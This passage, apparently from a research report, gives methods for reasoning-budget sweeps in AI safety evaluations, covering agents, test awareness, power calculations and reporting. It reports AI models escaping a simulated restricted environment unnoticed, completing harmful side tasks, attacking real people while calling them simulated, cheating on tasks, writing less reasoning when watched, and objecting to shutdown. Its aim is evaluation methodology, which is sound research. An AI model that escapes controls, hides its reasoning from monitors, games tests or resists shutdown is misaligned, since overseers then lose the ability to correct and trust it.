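A study that always enforced the budget it mentioned would measure only the 30% and 39% results, and might attribute the 9-point increase to 15,000 tokens of reasoning. The other two conditions show that changing the number in the prompt adds 8 points at either cap, while raising the cap adds only 1 point.

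Interpreting these rows still depends on how long the traces were. A model prompted with "1,024 tokens" may stop near that length whatever the cap, so the first row is a poor test of longer reasoning. The second row is a better test if the traces in its last cell ran well past 1,024 tokens. If they averaged 900, the higher cap had little or no effect.

It also helps to run the same scenarios with a second method of control, ideally one with different weaknesses. For example, a silent cap, which doesn't change the model's habits but interrupts its arguments, could be paired with an effort setting, which lets the model finish but may change its habits along with its reasoning.

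| Effort setting | Silent cap | Most likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior changes | Changes in the same direction | The amount of reasoning matters | Whether the two methods covered similar lengths |
| Changes | Flat | The setting acts through something else | Whether the model had already decided before the cap |
| Flat | Changes | Interrupted arguments or the answer cue | Whether the effort levels changed the length |
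| Changes | Changes in the opposite direction | At least one artifact is large | Results at matching lengths, and traces from both arms |
| Flat | Flat | Little effect in this range | Whether both methods changed the length |

Agreement is weaker evidence when the two methods share an artifact, as two wordings that both ask for more thought might.

### Agents

An agent works through many requests in a row, so the researcher has to decide whether the budget applies to each request or to the whole task. A cap of 4,000 tokens per request allows up to 200,000 over 50 requests and may never cut off any reasoning. A cap of 20,000 tokens for the whole task allows an average of 400 for each of those requests, but the agent may use it all early and have none left when it reaches the choice being tested. A study should therefore report reasoning length per task, per request and at the request where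 the agent makes that choice.

More effort may also produce more actions, and with them more chances to do harm. If every action has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, an agent that takes 10 actions does something harmful in 18% of tasks, and one that takes 30 does so in 45%:

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18, \qquad 1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45.$$

The agent's inclination at each step is the same. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent at high effort needs the rate per task, but a researcher studying whether reasoning changes the agent's choices needs the rate per opportunity.

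Results should include the success rate both per attempt and over all runs, because a model may refuse some runs. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. It got out of a simulated restricted environment without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, or about 16% of all runs. If a higher budget makes a model refuse more often, the success rate per attempt could rise while the rate over all runs falls, because only the more determined attempts remain.

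With thinking off, an agent can still plan in its messages to the user, in code comments, or in a notes file it rereads later. Measured reasoning length should therefore include everything the agent wrote before the decisive action. Researchers can also limit the visible text. In LinuxArena, Anthropic turned thinking off and used a prompt that allowed Mythos 5.1 one short sentence per turn, and the model still completed the harmful side task in about half of its attempts.

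The researcher also has to choose when to change the reasoning effort. Running the whole task at each effort level captures all of its effects, including early steps that lead the agent into different situations. The researcher can instead run the task at the default level, save the state just before the decisive request, and vary the effort only from there, which shows how reasoning affects that one choice. Running the whole task is closer to actual use, but results from the saved state are much easier to interpret.

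Agent results vary a lot between runs, so both versions need repeating. In the robotics study by Chen and colleagues, agents in the "low" condition led those in the "high" condition 57% to 41% on their first programs, but trailed 74% to 81% after two rounds of feedback. Each condition had only five runs per task, so chance may explain part of both gaps.

### Suspicion of a test

Longer reasoning may make a model more likely to suspect a test, so its behavior could improve at high reasoning budgets only because it suspects one. Real users, whose requests look less like tests, might not see that improvement.

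Models now very often suspect that they are being evaluated. In 96% of runs in AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网, though considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

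A model's suspicion that it is being watched can also affect how much reasoning it writes. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching them. The prompt should therefore mention monitoring at every reasoning budget or at none.

The simplest measure is the share of traces at each level that mention a possible test. The position of the first mention is also worth recording, because a suspicion in the first sentence can't result from the reasoning after it. The share may rise with the budget just because longer traces have more room for a suspicion the model would otherwise have left out. Anthropic found signs of such unwritten suspicion using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In one long simulated conversation with a dependent user, an early version of Mythos 5.1 seemed to treat the exchange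 as a graded exercise long before its visible reasoning briefly mentioned the possibility.

At a low reasoning budget, few mentions of a test are only weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one. Researchers with access to the model's internals should measure both mentions of a test and internal signs of test awareness at every budget. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a result from internal measurements in the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioral audit, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

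cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones wouldn't settle that, since the two kinds of run may differ in other ways. With suspicion in 96% of runs, there would also be only about four unsuspicious runs in every hundred.

It is better to set the model's awareness of being tested, just as it is better to set reasoning length. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat, adding a line to the prompt that said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it would be easy to add the same line at every level of a reasoning-effort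 sweep. If the line changes behavior a lot at low effort but hardly at all at high effort, one explanation is that the model had already worked out at high effort that it was being tested.

Discarding the runs in which the model suspects a test would remove more runs at some reasoning budgets than at others, and it could discard real evidence of harmful behavior. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI security test, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model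 reasons that nothing is real.

### What developers and evaluators do now

Anthropic's main alignment test for Mythos 5.1, a behavioral audit, covers several thinking and effort levels but isn't a sweep of them. An investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenario descriptions and could change the levels as it went. A judge model scored the results for self-preservation and several dozen other qualities. Anthropic published the average scores without breaking them down by level.

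Dividing the results by effort level wouldn't have been enough to show what effort does, because the investigator chose the level itself, perhaps in response to how the conversation was going. If it raised the effort whenever a scenario seemed about to produce bad behavior, high effort would look dangerous even if it had no effect. Randomly assigning a level to each session would solve this at no extra cost, although the investigator could then no longer vary effort to look for problems.

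Other tests in the same system card compare levels. SHADE-Arena comes closest to a sweep, with thinking off, low and maximum. Gray Swan's tests compare thinking on with thinking off for models that allow both, and the effect of thinking differs by model. Against the stronger of two automated attackers, and without extra safeguards, thinking lowered the share of successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 from 40.3% to 19.5%, but raised it on Claude Opus 5 from 84.9% to 90.9%. Fable 5.1 has results only with thinking on, because users can't turn it off. Anthropic ran its browser tests only at high effort.

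Evaluators outside the companies have taken different approaches. Nghiem and colleagues kept reasoning off or minimal in their main test to make results comparable across all 18 models. This makes the results less representative of ordinary use, where many of these models would reason first. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared low and high reasoning effort. Gema and colleagues tested questions on self-preservation and other risks across a wide range of reasoning budgets and models, which is still unusual.

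A result can be hard to use when its effort level isn't reported. Anthropic found that, on a test of factual questions without web search, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The description of the test doesn't include an effort level, so readers can't tell whether the two models ran at the same level or whether the difference would hold at another one.

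### A sweep for the shutdown question

An evaluation that combines these points could use GPT-OSS-120B, which has low, medium and high effort settings. Researchers can run this model themselves, so they can also cap its reasoning. The test consists of 100 human-written questions in which the model faces shutdown or replacement and can accept or object. Each question has two versions with the answer letters swapped, so a preference for (A) or (B) can't be mistaken for a preference about shutdown.

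The researchers run each version ten times in each arm, which gives 2,000 responses per arm and 18,000 in total. The number of runs needed depends on how small an effect they want to detect. For all responses, the temperature is 1.0, the output limit is 32,000 tokens, and the visible answer may contain only a letter. Every prompt has one extra sentence in the same place. Where the table lists no sentence, the researchers use a neutral one, "This question has two options."

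| Arm | Effort | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium | The researchers insert an empty trace |
| 2 | Low | Nothing |
| 3 | Medium (default) | Nothing |
| 4 | High | Nothing |
| 5 | High | Silent cap at the question's median length in arm 2, then a forced answer |
| 6 | Medium | "You have about 500 tokens for thinking." |
| 7 | Medium | "You have about 16,000 tokens for thinking." |
| 8 | Low | "This question is part of a test of AI behavior." |
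| 9 | High | "This question is part of a test of AI behavior." |

The researchers first run a pilot with 20 of the questions in arms 2, 4, 6 and 7 and look only at the reasoning lengths. They go ahead if the median length at high effort is at least four times the median at low effort. The difference may not be that large, because effort hardly changed this model's reasoning length on Hu and Wang's arithmetic problems. Arms 6 and 7 may well fail the same check, and they would then test only the effect of the wording.

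For each response, the researchers record the choice, the number of reasoning tokens, whether the trace reached a limit, and where, if anywhere, it mentions a test. They count unreadable answers separately in every arm.

Comparing arms 2, 3 and 4 shows the effect of the effort setting. Arm 5 helps explain that effect by limiting high-effort reasoning to the length of low-effort reasoning. Suppose the model objects to shutdown in 20% of responses at low effort and 30% at high effort. If the rate in arm 5 is about 21%, the increase nearly disappears at the shorter length, which suggests that the longer reasoning caused it. If the rate is about 29%, the increase was already present early in the trace, and the setting probably changed something other than length. The researchers also test the answer cue on some finished traces from arm 4.

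Arms 6 and 7 test a second method of control. Arms 1 and 3 have identical prompts, so wording doesn't explain the difference between them. Comparing arm 8 with arm 2, and arm 9 with arm 4, shows how much an announced test changes the answers at each end of the range.

The researchers can answer the question about ordinary use from arm 3 alone, at least for people who leave the setting at its default. For the worst case, they rerun the arm that had the most objections, with 2,000 new responses. On a closed model such as Claude Opus 5.5, they would have to leave out arms 1 and 5. They could still measure the effect of each effort level, but they would have much less evidence about whether reasoning length caused it.

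## How should the results of a sweep be analyzed and reported?

For the main result of a budget sweep, researchers should compare responses by requested budget and show the realized length beside it. Sorting the responses by realized length instead brings back the confounders that assigning the budgets had removed. Other mistakes can create or hide a trend, such as counting repeated runs of one scenario as independent evidence or leaving out runs that never reached an answer.

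### Requested budget on the axis

The main graph needs one point per requested budget, along with the median realized length, the spread, and the share of responses with no reasoning for each budget. Verma also expresses each miss as a percentage of the requested length, which makes misses easier to compare across budgets.

Unless a paper reports realized lengths, a reader can't tell whether the sweep changed how long the models reasoned. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models on the medium setting used only 7% to 20% of their reasoning budget, so raising it would probably have changed nothing. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), which tests models for cognitive biases, requested 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens from GPT-5.1 and got 116 to 118 each time. The researchers therefore estimated how bias changes with realized tokens. This is safe if the analysis uses the average length at each requested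 level, as Gema and colleagues did in their controlled graphs, but not if it uses the length of each individual response.

In an invented sweep, for example, half of the scenarios are simple and half contain a conflict. The model gives the self-preserving answer to 10% of the simple scenarios and 30% of the conflicts, and the effort level does not affect either rate. At low effort the model writes 500 tokens on simple scenarios and 1,500 on conflicts, and at high effort it writes three times as much on both.

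| Grouping | Group | Self-preserving answers |
|---|---|---|
| By requested effort | Low | 20% |
| | High | 20% |
| By realized length | 500 tokens | 10% |
| | 1,500 tokens | 20% |
| | 4,500 tokens | 30% |

The second grouping shows a smooth rise that the budget did not cause. Regrouping within each scenario would remove this artifact but not the differences between runs, such as whether the model was confused or suspected a test.

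Medical researchers learned this from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s. Among men given a placebo, those who took at least 80% of their pills had a five-year survival rate 10.9 percentage points higher than those who took fewer. The pills contained no drug, so the men who took them regularly must have differed in other ways. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, report that adjusting for the men's health before and during the trial removes most of the gap. They had dozens of medical measurements, but nobody has a comparable set of measurements for what goes wrong in a reasoning trace.

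*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, recommends an intention-to-treat analysis, but researchers often depart from it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 experimental studies in leading political science journals and found that 35 adjusted for, or selected on, something the treatment could have changed. Realized length is such a variable, since the requested budget is supposed to change it.

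A paper can still include a graph by realized length as a secondary result, labeled as a description of which responses deserve suspicion. An effect per 1,000 tokens is also a secondary result, because it further assumes that the request acts only through length.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a fall from 60% to 47%, the size of the change in Claude Sonnet 4's willingness to be turned off. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, which means that the test would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five, and would report a change one time in 20 if there were none. The number of independent runs needed at each level is

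$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.240+0.249)}{0.13^2} \approx 227.$$

A fall half as large would need about 900.

Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent runs, because they share its wording and its subject. Let $S$ be the number of scenarios, $m$ the number of runs of each, and $\rho$ the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The runs are then worth

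$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{S\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The table uses a correlation of 0.3.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 227 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 299 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |

With 100 scenarios, five runs of each are just enough to detect the 13-point fall. Doubling from ten runs per scenario to 20 adds the equivalent of only 29 independent runs, and no number of repeats would take that total past 333, so the money is much better spent on new scenarios.

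Treating related responses as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on one reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error that accounted for this grouping was about three times the naive one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, worded each question about traits such as self-interest in six ways and treated the question, not the wording, as the independent unit. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such calculations.

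A sweep runs the same scenarios at every level, an advantage that the table leaves out. The researcher can subtract each scenario's rate at low effort from its rate at high effort and average the differences. A scenario that provokes objections at every level then adds little noise. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two sets of results use the same questions. With 100 scenarios, ten runs each, and a correlation of 0.8 between the scenarios' underlying rates at the two levels, pairing lowers the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time from about 12 points to 7.

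(Miller also suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a 3-point difference. The example contains an arithmetic slip, and with its stated correlation of 0.5 about 730 would do.)

The calculation also depends on what the researcher wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on the questions in a test from performance on the wider set of questions like them. For a claim about only these 100 scenarios, the uncertainty drops from 7 points to about 5, because the choice of scenarios no longer contributes to it. A safety team usually wants to know about shutdown questions in general, so the 7-point figure is usually the relevant one.

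Lowering the temperature is a bad way to reduce noise. Miller points out that it changes the model's behavior and may just move the noise elsewhere. At a temperature of zero, a model that would otherwise split 60 to 40 between two answers to a scenario may give the more common one every time, and the differences between scenarios become larger.

A useful check that requires only extra runs is to sample every model configuration twice and compare the two samples, which should differ only by chance. Kaplan did this and found that, for self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. Kaplan also found that readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so all levels of a sweep should run on the same instance where possible.

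### Many trends, a few of them real

Gema and colleagues' 15 safety tasks and nine models give 135 trends. If reasoning length had no effect on any of them, a 5% test would still find about seven:

$$135 \times 0.05 = 6.75.$$

Their own rule, non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals, is stricter. Two equally precise and independent estimates would meet it by chance about 0.6% of the time, or roughly once in 135 comparisons. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all 23 of their clear trends, but the count doesn't show which trends are real.

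One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each trend. The Holm correction, which Nghiem and colleagues and *Entertain, then Cancel* use, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05/135, the second with 0.05/134, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but detecting the fall from 60% to 47% at the first threshold would take about 560 independent runs per level instead of 227.

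A less demanding option is to name one main comparison in advance, such as self-preservation at low against high effort in one model, and test it at the ordinary 5% level. Researchers can then treat the other 134 trends as leads for later tests. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, calls such preregistration best practice. Its scope excludes propensity evaluations, but the reasoning applies to them at least as strongly, because a propensity test often has dozens of categories and no obvious main one.

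Researchers should try to replicate any trend they found by searching, preferably on new scenarios. New responses to the old scenarios test only whether the trend came from chance in sampling, while new scenarios also test whether it depended on a few odd questions. After a preliminary run on seven traits, Kaplan chose two that had shifted most and wrote new questions for them. The drop in one of them shrank from about 18 points to 12 but was still clearly there, which is a good outcome for a trend found by searching.

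### Runs without an answer

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 runs at high effort hit the cap without an answer, and 120 of the other 920 show the unwanted behavior. The rate across all 1,000 runs is then between 12% and 20%, depending on what the 80 missing answers would have been. Dropping the unfinished runs would give a rate of 13% and hide that uncertainty.

The range matters most when the share of runs that finish differs between effort levels. If every run at low effort finished and 15% misbehaved, the change in the misbehavior rate from low to high effort could be anywhere from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 5. The sweep then doesn't show whether misbehavior rose or fell, even before allowing for sampling error. Researchers can address this by raising the output limit, or by forcing answers and reporting them as a separate result.

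Asking again until the model answers doesn't solve the problem of unfinished runs, because it replaces long runs with shorter ones. Kaplan first handled them this way, then tried cutting off the reasoning and forcing an answer. In one model fine-tuned on mostly harmful medical advice, good behavior dropped by about 1 point under the first method, which was too small to distinguish from noise, and by about 4 points under the second, which was detectable. Kaplan suggests the longest runs contain more of the bad behavior, but the evidence for this is weak.

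Sometimes the main effect is on how many questions the model leaves unanswered. When Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the prompt, the model's answers hardly changed, but it left 55 of 790 questions unanswered. With 100 correct exchanges, it answered all of them. A table with only the rate of bad answers would have shown almost no effect.

### Behaviors that hardly ever occur

If a behavior never appears in 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 300 runs in a row would avoid it about 5% of the time:

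$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

If a behavior never appears in a set of runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate 95% upper limit on its rate. For 300 runs the limit is 1%, which would allow up to 10,000 cases in a million conversations, so "we never observed it" can be a weak assurance. It is weaker still if the 300 runs come from only 30 scenarios, because runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results.

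Trends in rare behaviors are even harder to establish. Finding three cases in 300 runs at high effort and none in 300 at low effort is weak evidence of a trend, because three cases would all fall at the same effort level about one time in four even if effort made no difference. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. For most teams, it is more practical to find scenarios where the behavior is common enough to measure, and to say that the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

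### Flat curves and bent ones

When a sweep finds no significant change, the paper should report how large a change it could have missed. If the difference between low and high effort is 1 point, with a 90% interval from −3 to +5, the data are compatible with a rise of up to 5 points. A small study with an interval from −15 to +17 can't rule out large changes in either direction, but a summary table would list both results as "no effect".

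Such a bound holds only for the settings tested. With reasoning on, the fine-tuned model in Kaplan's study was within 3 points of a comparison model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its rate of good answers on self-interest was about 30 points lower.

A curve can also look flat when the researcher compares only its two ends or fits a straight line to it. If the rate of an unwanted behavior is 10% at low effort, 22% at medium and 11% at high, the ends differ by 1 percentage point and the fitted line is nearly level, but the rate more than doubles from low to medium effort.

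A curve can rise and then fall for several reasons. The model may think of an objection to shutdown after a little reasoning and of a reply to that objection after more. The average may also combine scenarios in which objections appear after 500 tokens with others in which they disappear after 5,000, even if no single scenario shows both a rise and a fall. The method of controlling reasoning length can also affect the curve's shape. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) varied the reasoning cap from 0 to 28,000 tokens, within a total output limit of 32,000. One model, CodeReason-7B, scored almost 20 points higher with a moderate cap than with its standard reasoning, perhaps because its uncapped traces left too little room for the program.

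The researcher should therefore plot every level and, if a bend seems plausible, specify a test for it in advance. A simple test is to subtract the average of the results at the two end levels from the result at the middle level, which gives 11.5 points in the example.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a sweep should give:

- The main comparison, and whether the researchers fixed it before they saw any results.
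- The model version, provider, dates, temperature, output limit and full prompt at each level.
- The number of scenarios, and the number of runs of each at every level.
- The requested budget, with the median and spread of realized length beside it.
- Counts at every level of responses with the behavior, responses without it, refusals, unreadable answers and unfinished runs, and the rule for retries.
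- The paired difference between levels, with an interval that allows for repeated runs of the same scenario.
- Every trend the researchers examined, any correction they applied, and the results of any rerun.
- For a flat curve or a count of zero, the largest change or rate that the data still allow.
- The full logs, where the researchers can release them safely.
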